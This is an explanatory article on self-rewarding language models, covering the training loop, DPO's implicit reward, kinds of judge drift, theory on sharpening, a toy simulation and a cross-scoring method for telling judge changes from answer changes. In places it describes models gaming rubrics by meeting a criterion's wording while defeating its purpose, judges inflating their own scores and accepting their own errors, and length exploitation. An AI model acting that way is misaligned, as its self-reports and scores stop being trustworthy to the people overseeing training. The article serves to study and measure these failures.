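# Measuring how a self-rewarding model's judging standard shifts over rounds of training

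## What is a self-rewarding model, and what would it mean for its standard to drift?

A self-rewarding language model scores its own answers and then trains on those scores, usually over several rounds. A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by sampling from them. To make its answers useful, developers need judgments about which answers are better. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model to score well with it. A self-rewarding model uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to write answers and to grade them, so each round of training can change how it grades as well as how it writes.

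Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They wanted the grader to change during training because, they argued, a frozen reward model can be no better than the human data behind it, whereas a grader inside the model could improve along with the model. A grader that can change can also get worse. Researchers still build on the idea. One variant of *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, uses the model in training as the judge instead of GPT-5.4.

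### The training loop

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, and two small sets of seed data. Both sets came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had ranked alternative replies. The first set had 3,200 human-written prompts with top-ranked replies. The second set, for training the model to judge replies, had 1,630 examples, each with a prompt, a reply, a short justification and a score out of five.

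No human wrote those justifications or scores. Open Assistant has only rankings, so the researchers had a model fine-tuned on the first set write the evaluations, and kept the ones whose scores put the replies in the same order as the human ranking. They also threw out some examples with a score of 4, which was so common that it skewed the set. Fine-tuning the base model (M0) on both sets gave M1, the first judge of the run. A round then goes like this:

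1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the seed prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt, sampling at random so that they differ.
3. The same model reads each answer together with a scoring rubric, and writes a brief justification and a score. Random sampling makes the scores vary too, so it scores each answer three times and the researchers take the average.
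4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a training pair, one preferred and one rejected. A prompt whose answers all score the same yields no pair.
5. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the pairs. The result is the next model, which writes and scores the answers of the next round.

M1 produced 3,964 pairs, which were used to train M2. M2 produced 6,942 pairs, which were used to train M3, the last model in the experiment. Claude 2, an outside model, compared answers to help determine when to end each training run, but it did none of the scoring.

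The rubric is additive, with up to five points. An answer earns the first point for being relevant and giving some information, and the second for addressing a substantial part of the question, even if it does not resolve it. It earns the third for usefully answering the basic elements of the question, regardless of who seems to have written it. The fourth point requires a clear, direct, complete and well-organized reply from an AI assistant's perspective. The fifth requires a reply that is closely tailored to the question, has no unnecessary content and reflects expert knowledge. None of the five criteria explicitly covers factual correctness, so a judge has to decide how much to penalize an error in an otherwise helpful and well-organized answer.

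The wording of a rubric also matters. Yuan and colleagues tried another five-point rubric that covered much the same qualities but described each score as a separate grade. They gave both rubrics to one model, fine-tuned on the first seed set only. The model agreed with the human order on 65.1% of pairs with the additive rubric but only 26.6% with the other, where its rankings correlated negatively with the human ones. The weights were identical, so a judging standard (the rule a judge follows in practice, as its verdicts show) depends on both the model and the prompt. Judge drift therefore has to mean a change in the verdicts on the same items under the same prompt.

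The researchers added no judging examples after M1. The training pairs reward good answers but don't directly reward good verdicts, so if M3 judges differently from M1, that is a side effect of learning to answer differently.

### Two standards in one model

The last step of the loop brings in a second standard. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the usual training objective, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, normally the model as it was before this training. A number β sets the price of moving away. For any reward r, the model that best meets the objective has a known form:

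π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π(y | x) the probability that the trained model gives the answer, and π₀(y | x) the probability under the reference model. Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The final term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. The remaining term, β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ], is the implicit reward. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more probable than it was under the reference model.

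DPO uses this to skip the separate reward model. It assumes that the chance of one answer being preferred to another is σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). It then adjusts the weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Writing y₊ for the preferred answer and y₋ for the rejected one, the quantity to minimize is the average over all pairs of

−log σ( β · log[ π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x) ] − β · log[ π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x) ] )

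Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.1. Suppose training with this value makes the preferred answer 148 times as probable as before and leaves the rejected answer's probability unchanged. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, so the difference in implicit reward is about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the model's probabilities now imply odds of 62 to 38 in favour of the preferred answer.

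A self-rewarding model trained with DPO has two standards. One appears in the scores it writes when prompted to judge. The other is implicit in the probabilities it assigns to responses, and anyone with access to the weights can compute it without prompting the model to judge.

A model's two standards need not agree. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the loop for three rounds on Mistral-7B, a model about a tenth the size of Llama 2 70B, and checked both standards on the same pairs. The standards disagreed on 49.5% of newly generated pairs in the first round, 50.3% in the second and 52.5% in the third. On the pairs that had just been used for training, the figures were 50.0%, 48.6% and 48.3%. These rates are close to chance, but the prompted judge in these runs was right only about half the time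 on RewardBench, a public test made of answer pairs with known preferences, and a judge that guesses will disagree with any other standard on about half of all pairs. The result therefore shows that one model's two standards can be unrelated, but not that they are coherent rules in conflict. A larger model that judges well might give quite different results. When the two standards did agree, their shared verdict was more accurate than either one alone.

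Some versions of the method use the model's own probabilities to score answers. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) found that when Llama models of about 7 billion parameters judged answers by prompting, their performance fell in the first round of training on self-assigned preferences. The researchers instead ranked answers by implicit reward, with the initial model as a fixed reference. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical study, drops the reference and uses an answer's log-probability as its score. In these versions, the standard has to shift whenever the model learns, because learning changes those probabilities.

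Any measurement depends on the reference model. If the reference is the initial model, the implicit reward reflects the cumulative effect of training since the start. If the reference is updated each round to the previous round's model, the implicit reward reflects only the latest round, and it can look very different between rounds even if training has pushed steadily in one direction.

The two standards may also respond to different things. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same preference data, using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, then tested the reward models on paraphrased or translated answers. The implicit reward models did worse than the explicit ones and depended more on the specific wording. Raising the reward for one answer could leave the reward for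 an equivalent answer in different words unchanged, or even lower it. The main conclusions also held when implicit reward models were compared with models asked directly whether an answer was good. But when the subject changed to mathematics or code, the implicit reward models did as well as the explicit ones or better.

Another of their experiments shows that the quality of a model's answers is a poor guide to the quality of its standard. They trained a small model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. On new networks, the model's implicit reward identified the true cycle 99.3% of the time, but the model could not write a single correct cycle itself.

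### What the drift is measured from

Drift in a standard has to be measured against a fixed reference. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, that reference could be the written rubric, the human-ranked seed examples, or the behaviour of the first judge, M1. These three differed from the start. People ranked the Open Assistant replies before this rubric existed, and Yuan and colleagues used those rankings only to filter the judging examples. M1 agreed with held-out human rankings on only 78.7% of pairs.

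Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A is two lines in the style of a forum post, and its method works. Answer B is a well-organized page in the voice of an assistant, but its method works less well. Human readers rank A first. B earns more points under the rubric, because the fourth point goes to a complete, organized reply from an assistant's standpoint. M1 scores A higher, while M3 scores B higher. M3 has therefore moved towards the rubric and away from both the human ranking and M1, the first judge. On another question, two answers might deserve equal points under the rubric, and human readers might prefer the shorter one. If M1 scores the longer answer higher and M3 scores the shorter one higher, M3 has moved towards the human ranking and, again, away from M1.

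The first judge, M1, is the natural baseline for testing whether the judge has changed, and a convenient one, since it can score any answer at any time. It is a bad baseline for testing whether the change did harm, because M1 had faults of its own. Testing for harm requires comparing the judge's verdicts with the specification, meaning whatever the judge was supposed to apply. If the specification is the human rankings, the comparison is straightforward but covers only the answers that people ranked. If it is the rubric, a person or another model has to interpret and apply it, so in practice the judge's verdicts are compared with that reader's verdicts.

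*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a drift test that combines two baselines, human labels and the judge's own starting point. It is meant for companies that use a language model to grade their product every day and cannot tell whether falling scores mean a worse product or a changed judge. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with human labels. Because the items and labels never change, only a change in the judge can shift the gap between its scores and the labels. The test compares the current gap with the gap at the start, not with zero, so a judge that began too generous and now agrees with the human labels would set off the alarm, as would one that was moving away from them. This suits a company that wants to know whether a supplier has swapped the judge without telling it. In self-rewarding training, the designers hope the judge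 will improve, so they would have to investigate further to learn whether an alarm reflected improvement or decline.

### Four kinds of change

Verdicts can change in several ways, and some matter more for training than others. For example, a judge might score accuracy and clarity, each out of 5, and give accuracy 70% of the weight. It scores four answers to one prompt. P is accurate and clear (4 and 4), Q is accurate but unclear (4 and 2), R is clear but less accurate (2 and 4), and S is poor on both counts (1 and 1). The table shows the judge's original scores and its scores after each kind of change.

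| | P | Q | R | S | Training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 | P over S |
| Shift in leniency (everything up by 0.8) | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 | P over S |
| Reweighting (accuracy now 40%) | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 | P over S |
| Reordering (P and Q trade places) | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 | Q over S |
| Loss of discrimination | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | none |

A shift in leniency raises or lowers the scores without changing their order. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards which differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same best model. A judge that raises every score by the same amount therefore produces the same training pairs as before. The shift matters when the score itself is used, for example when an answer must reach a pass mark, or when someone takes a rising average score as a sign that the model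 is improving.

This kind of drift has happened in a real run. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an extended loop in which the model also judges its own judgments and trains on the ones it rates best. To see how the judge changed, the researchers had each version score answers from the original, untrained model. The mean score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. Because the answers came from the same fixed model each time, better answers cannot explain the rise.

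If a judge keeps getting more generous, its scores eventually cluster near the maximum of 5, and good and mediocre answers get the same score. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lists this among the limits of its method, although for a while its judge avoided the problem by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, despite instructions to use whole numbers. Yuan and colleagues saw a clearer case when they left out the seed examples for judging. Most scores were 4, some were in the wrong format, and the first round yielded 541 usable pairs, compared with 3,964 in the main run. This kind of failure is easy to notice because it leaves so little training data.

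Reordering means the judge now ranks the answers to a prompt differently. A common measure is Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs on which two rankings agree, subtracts those on which they disagree, and divides by the total number of pairs. Four answers make six pairs, so one swap between neighbours lowers tau from 1 to about 0.67. The loop keeps only the best and worst answers for training, so reordering the ones in between doesn't affect what the model learns in that round.

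Reweighting is a change in how much each quality counts, and it is visible only when the judge compares answers that are each better in a different quality. In the table, Q and R trade places for this reason, while P beats S at any weighting because it is both more accurate and clearer. A test set in which the accurate answers are usually also the clear ones would show almost none of the change, and the training pairs might not show it for a while either. Reweighting can't explain the swap of P and Q in the fourth row. Q is less clear than P and no more accurate, so no positive weights on accuracy and clarity could put it first. The judge must be responding to something else, perhaps length or tone.

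The four kinds of drift overlap in practice. Reweighting often causes reordering, and a leniency shift near the top of the scale leads to lost discrimination. It is still useful to separate them because each measure misses some of them. For example, the average score can stay level while the order changes completely, and comparing rankings cannot detect a uniform rise in scores.

### Why a better judge also changes its verdicts

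A judge that becomes more accurate must have changed some of its verdicts, but the size of the gain is a poor guide to how many. Yuan and colleagues found that agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% of pairs for M1 to 81.7% for M3. If every verdict is a choice between two answers, the share that changed could be anywhere from 3% to 39.6%. It would be 3% if M3 fixed some of M1's mistakes and made no new ones, and 39.6% if M3 fixed all of M1's mistakes (21.3% of pairs) and made new ones on other pairs (18.3%).

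Zhou and colleagues raise the same possibility for their own results. They suggest that a later judge may give labels that are "better but inconsistent" with those of the earlier one, which would mean the model trained in the earlier round on labels that the improved judge would change. They also offer another explanation, that the judge did not improve much because nothing trained it to judge. A rate of disagreement cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, but in their case the prompted judge's near-chance accuracy on RewardBench makes the second more likely.

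A steady judge is not necessarily a good one either. If it repeats all of M1's verdicts, it also repeats M1's mistakes, and the model trains on them every round.

### "Semantic drift" in the research on rubrics

In related work on rubrics, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines semantic drift as a change in what a rubric's criteria mean over the course of training, even when the rubric's text stays the same. It names three causes. First, the answers change as the model improves, and "factual accuracy" means something different when most answers are correct than when most are wrong. Second, the model learns to game the rubric by meeting the wording of a criterion while defeating its purpose. Third, the evaluator itself changes during training, so the same words lead to different scores.

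Only the third is judge drift in the sense used here. The first two concern what the judge has to read, so they can occur even if the judge never changes. The judge doesn't change in either of the survey's examples. In EvoLM, a system that learns to write its own rubrics, the criteria went from a general call for mathematical accuracy to a statement of the particular correct answer. The text of the rubric changed, contrary to the definition, and a frozen judge applied it. In Constitutional AI, a method in which written principles guide a model's feedback, excessive training led to boilerplate and overly harsh replies. That method trains against a separate, fixed reward model, so the change was in the answers. Shan and Shao give a general description of a changing evaluator, the cause that matters most in self-rewarding training, but no measured case.

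They do separate intended from unintended drift, and count EvoLM's sharper criteria as the intended kind. They also propose a way to measure drift. Each version of the judge scores the same frozen, varied set of answers on a given criterion, and the drift at round t is

1 − corr(sₜ, s₀)

where s₀ and sₜ are the scores at the start and at round t, and corr is a correlation such as Spearman's, which compares rank orders. The result is 0 if the order is unchanged and 2 if it is exactly reversed. A drop in correlation beyond some limit would prompt a human audit or a new rubric.

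The formula is easy to apply, but it would handle some of the four kinds of change badly. A uniform shift in leniency leaves the correlation at 1, so the measured drift is zero. If the judge gives every answer the same score, the correlation is undefined. Improvement counts as drift because the baseline is the first judge, though Shan and Shao also suggest tying the scores to human labels or to a strong fixed judge. Pooling answers to many prompts can also hide drift. If some prompts reliably draw better answers than others, the overall correlation may stay high while the judge reorders the answers within each prompt, and DPO learns only from that order. A judge that samples its scores at random will not correlate perfectly even with itself, so a drift of 0.1 means little without knowing how much drift the formula gives between two runs of the first judge. Shan and Shao present semantic drift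 as a synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding, and they write that "empirical validation remains open" for their measure.

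## Why would training on its own verdicts change how a model judges?

A self-rewarding model's verdicts can change even if the wording of its rubric stays the same. One cause is that the model answers and judges with the same weights. Any bias in the early verdicts also affects which answers the model learns from next. As the answers change, the judge scores kinds of writing it has not scored before.

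### Shared weights

Agreement with human rankings rose between M1 and M3, although the training pairs did not resemble judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that applying a rubric is a form of following instructions, so a model that follows instructions better will also judge better. They did not test this, and one of their measures fell slightly in the last round. Of the answers given a perfect 5, people had ranked 44.3% first when M2 was the judge and 43.2% when M3 was.

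Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, isolated the effect of learning to answer on judging. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, with rewards from a program that compared final answers with a key, not from the models' own verdicts. Each model then marked another model's solutions as right or wrong. Judging accuracy rose from 45.6% to 46.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell from 59.8% to 55.2% for the 3-billion model, and rose from 64.5% to 68.8% for the 7-billion model. Learning to answer can therefore help or harm judging, but three models are too few to show whether the direction depends on size. Training on judging alone, with correct labels, raised accuracy by 5 to 17 points in all three. When the labels come from the model itself, as in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, scores can inflate instead.

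Accuracy can also stay level while the judge changes in other ways. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained Google's small Gemma-4 4B model to argue about moral dilemmas taken from novels. The model writes eight arguments about a dilemma and compares every pair in both orders, for 56 judgments in all. If its preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie. The model is rewarded for writing arguments that win these comparisons, but not for judging them well.

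The researchers tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that people had rated, both before and after training. On the 6,433 pairs where both versions gave a stable verdict, they chose the human favourite about equally often (82.4% before, 82.2% after). But the share of pairs without a stable verdict rose from 33.5% to 47.3%, so about 3,500 pairs lost a stable verdict and about 1,500 gained one. The judge samples its verdicts at random, which would explain some changes in both directions, but not such a large imbalance. The judge has partly lost its ability to tell arguments apart, which leaves the model with less to learn from.

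The same model became more consistent at giving moral advice. On ambiguous dilemmas from a public test, swapping the order of the two options changed its choice 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% after. This comes from a single training run, but it is evidence against the idea that whatever improves a model's answers will also improve its judging.

### Biases that feed themselves

A uniform shift in leniency does not affect DPO, and many recent methods cancel it out too, because they score each answer relative to its group by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This fully removes only a uniform shift or stretch of the scale. If scores bunch up near the top, the answers keep their order but the relative sizes of their rewards change. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) describes the method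 more loosely, as absorbing shifts in a judge's scoring that keep the order of the answers, but not a bias in what the judge rewards.

A preference for longer answers does carry over from one round to the next. Suppose M1 chose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. If that held for all 3,964 pairs in its training data, about 2,180 pairs would train the model to write more and about 1,780 to write less. M2 would then write longer answers, because DPO encourages verbosity whenever the preferred answers are systematically longer (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, 2026). Unless the preference had faded, M2 would also choose the longer ones among those answers.

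In the original experiment, the mean length of answers to a standard set of test prompts rose from 1,092 characters for M1 to 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for part of the apparent improvement, since longer answers tend to get higher ratings.

Answers can grow longer even when the judge never changes, so this growth does not show that the judge's preference for length increased. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, with a frozen reward model as the judge. Average answer length rose from about 1,400 characters to about 5,600, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's answers, and some of the text was meaningless repetition. When they added a length penalty from the second round on, the average stayed near 2,000. To find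 out whether a self-rewarding judge's preference for length has increased, one has to estimate from its verdicts how much weight it gives to length.

When a model judges by implicit reward, training can directly strengthen its preference for longer answers. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, so the implicit reward is also a sum. Suppose training has made every token in a certain style 1% more probable. With β = 0.1, a 200-token answer in that style gets a reward of about 0.2 and a 400-token answer about 0.4, even if the second half adds nothing. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the answers that won on implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than those that lost. With a length penalty, they were 21 characters shorter.

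A penalty can also remove the judge's preference for length without stopping the arguments from getting longer. In the moral-argument experiment, the judge favoured longer arguments, and a penalty based on each argument's length relative to the other seven cancelled this preference. The average length still grew from 780 words to 1,078. The penalty doesn't change if all eight arguments grow in proportion. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues think the model was learning a style that happened to take more words. Of all the features they measured, the reward most favoured words like "must" and "should", and their use rose sharply between the first and second pass through the training data. They never trained against a fixed judge, so they cannot tell whether self-judging caused the change in style.

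A model's mistakes can also feed back into its training if it fails to notice them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written each one. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each writer's errors were. At those ratios, a model that accepts 20% of other models' errors would accept about 37% to 68% of comparable errors of its own. None of the models was training on its verdicts, so the study shows how errors could enter the training loop but not that training entrenches them.

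### Unfamiliar answers

M1 learned to judge from replies that people had written. One round later, M2 was judging answers in its own style, which were 42% longer than M1's. Such a change in the answers can affect even a judge whose weights stay fixed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that frozen feedback may cover a model's answers poorly once the model has changed. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports one such case, in which a frozen judge passed 65% of wrong answers at first and 89% after the model had trained.

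Some judges do better on new material. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested two judges that estimate the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated both on answers from four other models, froze them, and used them to train a small Qwen3 model. In each run, they compared the judges' estimates for 25,600 of that model's answers with an answer key. The average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was 0.074 for one judge and 0.141 for the other. Both were too cautious, whereas Zhou's judge was too generous, so new material can make a judge err in either direction.

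New material can also change which criteria matter most in a judge's verdicts. The Gemma judge gave an overall preference and separate ones for logic, rhetoric and dialectic (how well an argument deals with opposing views). On human-written arguments, its overall preference matched its preference on rhetoric most often. On the model's own arguments, its overall preference followed dialectic most closely and rhetoric least. The judge was also changing while it scored the model's arguments, so the new material may not fully explain the shift.

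### What the theory proves

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses a simplified loop mathematically. The loop has no rubric and no judging prompt. The reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model,

rₜ(x, y) = log πₜ(y | x)

so the model rewards whatever it was already most likely to write. Each round uses n examples, each with a prompt and two answers from the current model. Training adjusts the model until the difference in implicit reward between the two answers matches the difference in their log-probabilities. The current model serves as the reference.

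Putting this reward into the earlier formula for the best model gives the exact result of one round, where ∝ means "proportional to":

πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them so they add up to one. They become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after one round, and about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 after two. With β = 0.1, the first answer would reach about 0.996 in a single round.

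In theory, training on its own verdicts strengthens a model's initial preferences without changing how it ranks the answers, so a wrong answer that starts at the top stays there. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this process sharpening. It improves performance when the answers a model is most certain of are also its best ones. Real training only approximates the theoretical result, so the ranking of some answers could still change.

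The theorems concern the model's confidence in its favourite answer, whether or not that answer is correct. They measure the starting model's hesitancy by κ₀, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of its favourite answer. If that probability is always 0.01, κ₀ is 100. The first theorem covers a single round. In the worst case, the share of prompts on which the new model gives its favourite a probability of 1/2 or less is at least of the order of

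√( κ₀ · log|Π| / n )

where |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from. A very hesitant model may therefore need a great many examples to become confident in one round.

The main theorem covers T rounds. For any δ between 0 and 1, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite a probability of 1 − δ or less is, with high probability, at most of the order of

1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

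c is the lowest probability that any version of the model assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. Both must be above zero. The theorem also assumes that β is small (at most about 1/√n) and that the exact result of each round is among the models that training can reach. Constants and logarithmic factors are left out.

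Only the second term in the brackets contains κ₀, and it shrinks exponentially as T grows. Since c is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, κ₀ can't be more than 1/c. The shrinking term is therefore never larger than the constant one, and extra rounds can at best halve the bound. This is a weaker result than the conclusion in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that repeated rounds overcome a poor start. With n = 10,000, c = 0.01 and κ₀ = 100, the expression in brackets is 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10. A hesitant starting model also makes c small, which permanently raises the constant term. More rounds can reduce the effect of the starting model's hesitancy, but the theorem does not imply that its preferences fade.

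If the loop's only feedback is the model's own verdicts, the model gets no new information about any outside standard, so growing confidence is not evidence of growing accuracy. This also holds for a judge that scores with a rubric. The paper describes the early rounds as "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". In practice, the Gemma model's accuracy at choosing the right moral for a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4% while its moral advice became steadier.

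The guarantees do not carry over to rubric scores, because a rubric score need not track the probability of the answer. Training can therefore reorder the scores, and the theorems do not limit how much. The proofs also cover only finite sets of models and a simple linear class, not the transformers used in current language models.

The paper's prediction of fast early gains followed by a plateau does not fit well with Yuan and colleagues' results, though it cites them, among others, as a match. Their model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose by 5.4 percentage points from M1 to M2 and by 5.1 from M2 to M3.

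### A toy simulation

Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, simulated a loop in which the judge changes along with the answers. The simulation is a toy, with no language, prompts or rubric. Each "answer" is a string of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are only 4,096 possible answers, each with a fixed true quality hidden from the judge. One small neural network writes the answers and another scores them. The judge partly agrees with the true quality at first, then trains on the writer's answers after each writer update. Because the two networks are separate, shared weights cannot cause the drift. With so few possible answers, Sarr could calculate the average quality and the judge's agreement with the truth exactly.

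In most of the five baseline runs, true quality rose sharply in the first iteration and then barely moved. One run got stuck at a much lower level. The judge's average score for the writer's answers rose throughout, while its agreement with true quality fell. By the third iteration the writer was producing almost the same answer every time, so the judge was learning from an increasingly narrow range of answers.

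Sarr also tried other ways of running the judge. The table shows the results at the end of training, with agreement measured by Spearman's correlation over all possible answers.

| How the judge was run | True quality | Agreement with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Updated after every writer update (baseline) | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Updated once every 10 writer updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
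| The same, with corrections from a small set of true scores | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Continually corrected with true scores | 2.21 | 0.99 |

The frozen judge stayed much closer to the truth than the baseline judge, but the answers were hardly any better. Judge drift alone therefore can't explain why quality stalled. Sarr attributes the stall to drift combined with the writer's early collapse onto a few answers. Slower updates to the judge delayed that collapse. The gains from slower updates may be somewhat overstated, because Sarr tried several update schedules and reported the best.

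The timing is unlikely to carry over to real models. Sarr notes that the ceiling comes after one iteration here, while the literature often describes it after three or four, and suggests that the collapse finishes sooner because this world is so small.

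## When self-assigned scores rise, has the judge changed or have the answers?

Sarr could tell that the judge's rising scores were misleading because every answer in the simulation had a known quality. A real self-rewarding run usually records only the scores that each version of the model gives to its own answers. If the average rises from 3.0 to 4.2 out of 5, the answers may have improved, the judge may have become more generous, or both. Yuan and colleagues' loop also uses newly written prompts each round, and an easier batch would raise the average too. Using the same prompts every round rules out that explanation, but the rise could still come from the answers, the judge, or both.

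Researchers in coevolution, where two populations of programs adapt to each other, met this difficulty in the 1990s. If one population is a set of tests and the other a set of candidates trying to pass them, the pass rate can stay level while both improve. In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, Bader-Natal and Pollack describe a generation table, whose rows are successive generations of one population and whose columns are generations of the other. Each cell holds the result of pairing the two, and two cells are comparable only if they share a row or a column. Cells on the diagonal, where each generation meets its contemporaries, share neither. A self-rewarding model's record of its own scores is such a diagonal, because the judge and the answers both change each round.

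### Splitting the rise

Each cell of the cross-scoring table, S(i, j), is the mean score that judge version i gives to the answers of model version j on one fixed set of prompts. Version 0 is the first version that can judge, which was M1 in Yuan and colleagues' run. The training record supplies S(0,0) and S(1,1). The other two cells require extra scoring, in which the old judge scores the new answers, S(0,1), and the new judge scores the old answers, S(1,0).

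Adding and subtracting S(0,1) splits the rise in two:

S(1,1) − S(0,0) = [ S(0,1) − S(0,0) ] + [ S(1,1) − S(0,1) ]

In the first bracket the judge stays the same and the answers change, so this is the answer part. In the second the answers stay the same and the judge changes, so this is the judge part. Adding and subtracting S(1,0) works just as well:

S(1,1) − S(0,0) = [ S(1,1) − S(1,0) ] + [ S(1,0) − S(0,0) ]

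Here the answer part comes first again, but the new judge measures it, and the judge part comes from the old answers. The two splits generally give different numbers, as in this invented example:

| | Answers from version 0 | Answers from version 1 | Answer part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge version 0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Judge version 1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| Judge part | 0.5 | 0.8 | |

The total rise is 1.2. With the first split, 0.4 comes from the answers and 0.8 from the judge. With the second, 0.7 comes from the answers and 0.5 from the judge. The judge therefore accounts for two-thirds of the rise or less than half, depending on the order. Both orders are valid. The 0.4 is how much the score would have risen if the developers had kept the old judge, and the 0.5 is how much higher the new judge scores the original answers than the old judge did.

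The gap between the two splits is the interaction:

S(1,1) − S(1,0) − S(0,1) + S(0,0) = 4.2 − 3.5 − 3.4 + 3.0 = 0.3

The new judge adds 0.5 to the old answers' scores and 0.8 to the new ones', so it raises scores more for answers in the new style. The result is clearest in three parts: 0.4 for the change in answers, 0.5 for the judge's general leniency and 0.3 for the interaction. Splitting the interaction equally would give 0.55 for the answers and 0.65 for the judge, which is simpler but hides the extra increase for new-style answers. That extra increase may matter more for training than the general leniency, which leaves DPO's pairs unchanged. If the judge now gives higher scores for some feature of the new style, and the four answers to a prompt differ in that feature, its scores may produce different pairs.

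An interaction can also have benign causes. The new judge might have learned to recognize real improvements that the old judge missed, or it might spread its scores more widely. If it multiplied every difference by 1.75, the old judge's gap of 0.4 would become 0.7 without changing the order of the answers. Scoring the old answers alone can test for this, since a judge that stretches the scale will also widen the gaps among them. When scores are high, the top of the scale may hide an interaction or even make it negative, because a judge can't add 0.8 to answers that already score 4.6 out of 5.

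*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that scores for the same old answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 as the judge changed. This rise measures the judge's effect on old answers, but it does not show whether later judges were even more generous to answers in their own style.

Exam agencies make the same comparison with human scorers. When a test reuses questions that call for written answers, the agency has to check whether its current scorers have drifted from the original scoring. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) examines this problem. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a testing programme for American schools, gives its current scorers a pool of responses that earlier scorers have already marked, and compares the two sets of scores. The difference between them corresponds to S(1,0) − S(0,0). A developer who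 has kept the old weights can also obtain S(0,1), but an agency would struggle to, because it can't give this year's papers to last year's scorers as they were last year.

### Computing the table from saved checkpoints

To fill in the table, a developer saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, from each round. The developer also chooses a set of prompts that training never uses. Each checkpoint answers the prompts once, and the answers are saved. Every checkpoint then scores all the saved answers, with the same judging prompt and sampling settings. Each cell holds the average score that one checkpoint gave to one set of answers.

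Saving the answers is safer than regenerating them later. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, Fetanat (2026) regenerated code from two trained checkpoints. Unlike the answers saved from the original runs, 63.0% of the new output from one checkpoint and 66.9% from the other was not valid code. Fetanat could not find the cause. A table built from the regenerated answers would have described different answers from those originally scored.

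The individual scores are also worth keeping, both to compute Kendall's tau between two judges' rankings of the same answers and to estimate uncertainty. With 128 prompts, for example, one can compute the interaction for each prompt. If its standard deviation across prompts is 1 point, the standard error of the mean is 1/√128, or about 0.09, so an interaction of 0.3 is clearly larger than chance would explain. Fetanat did not keep the judges' per-prompt verdicts and so could not say whether some small gains were real.

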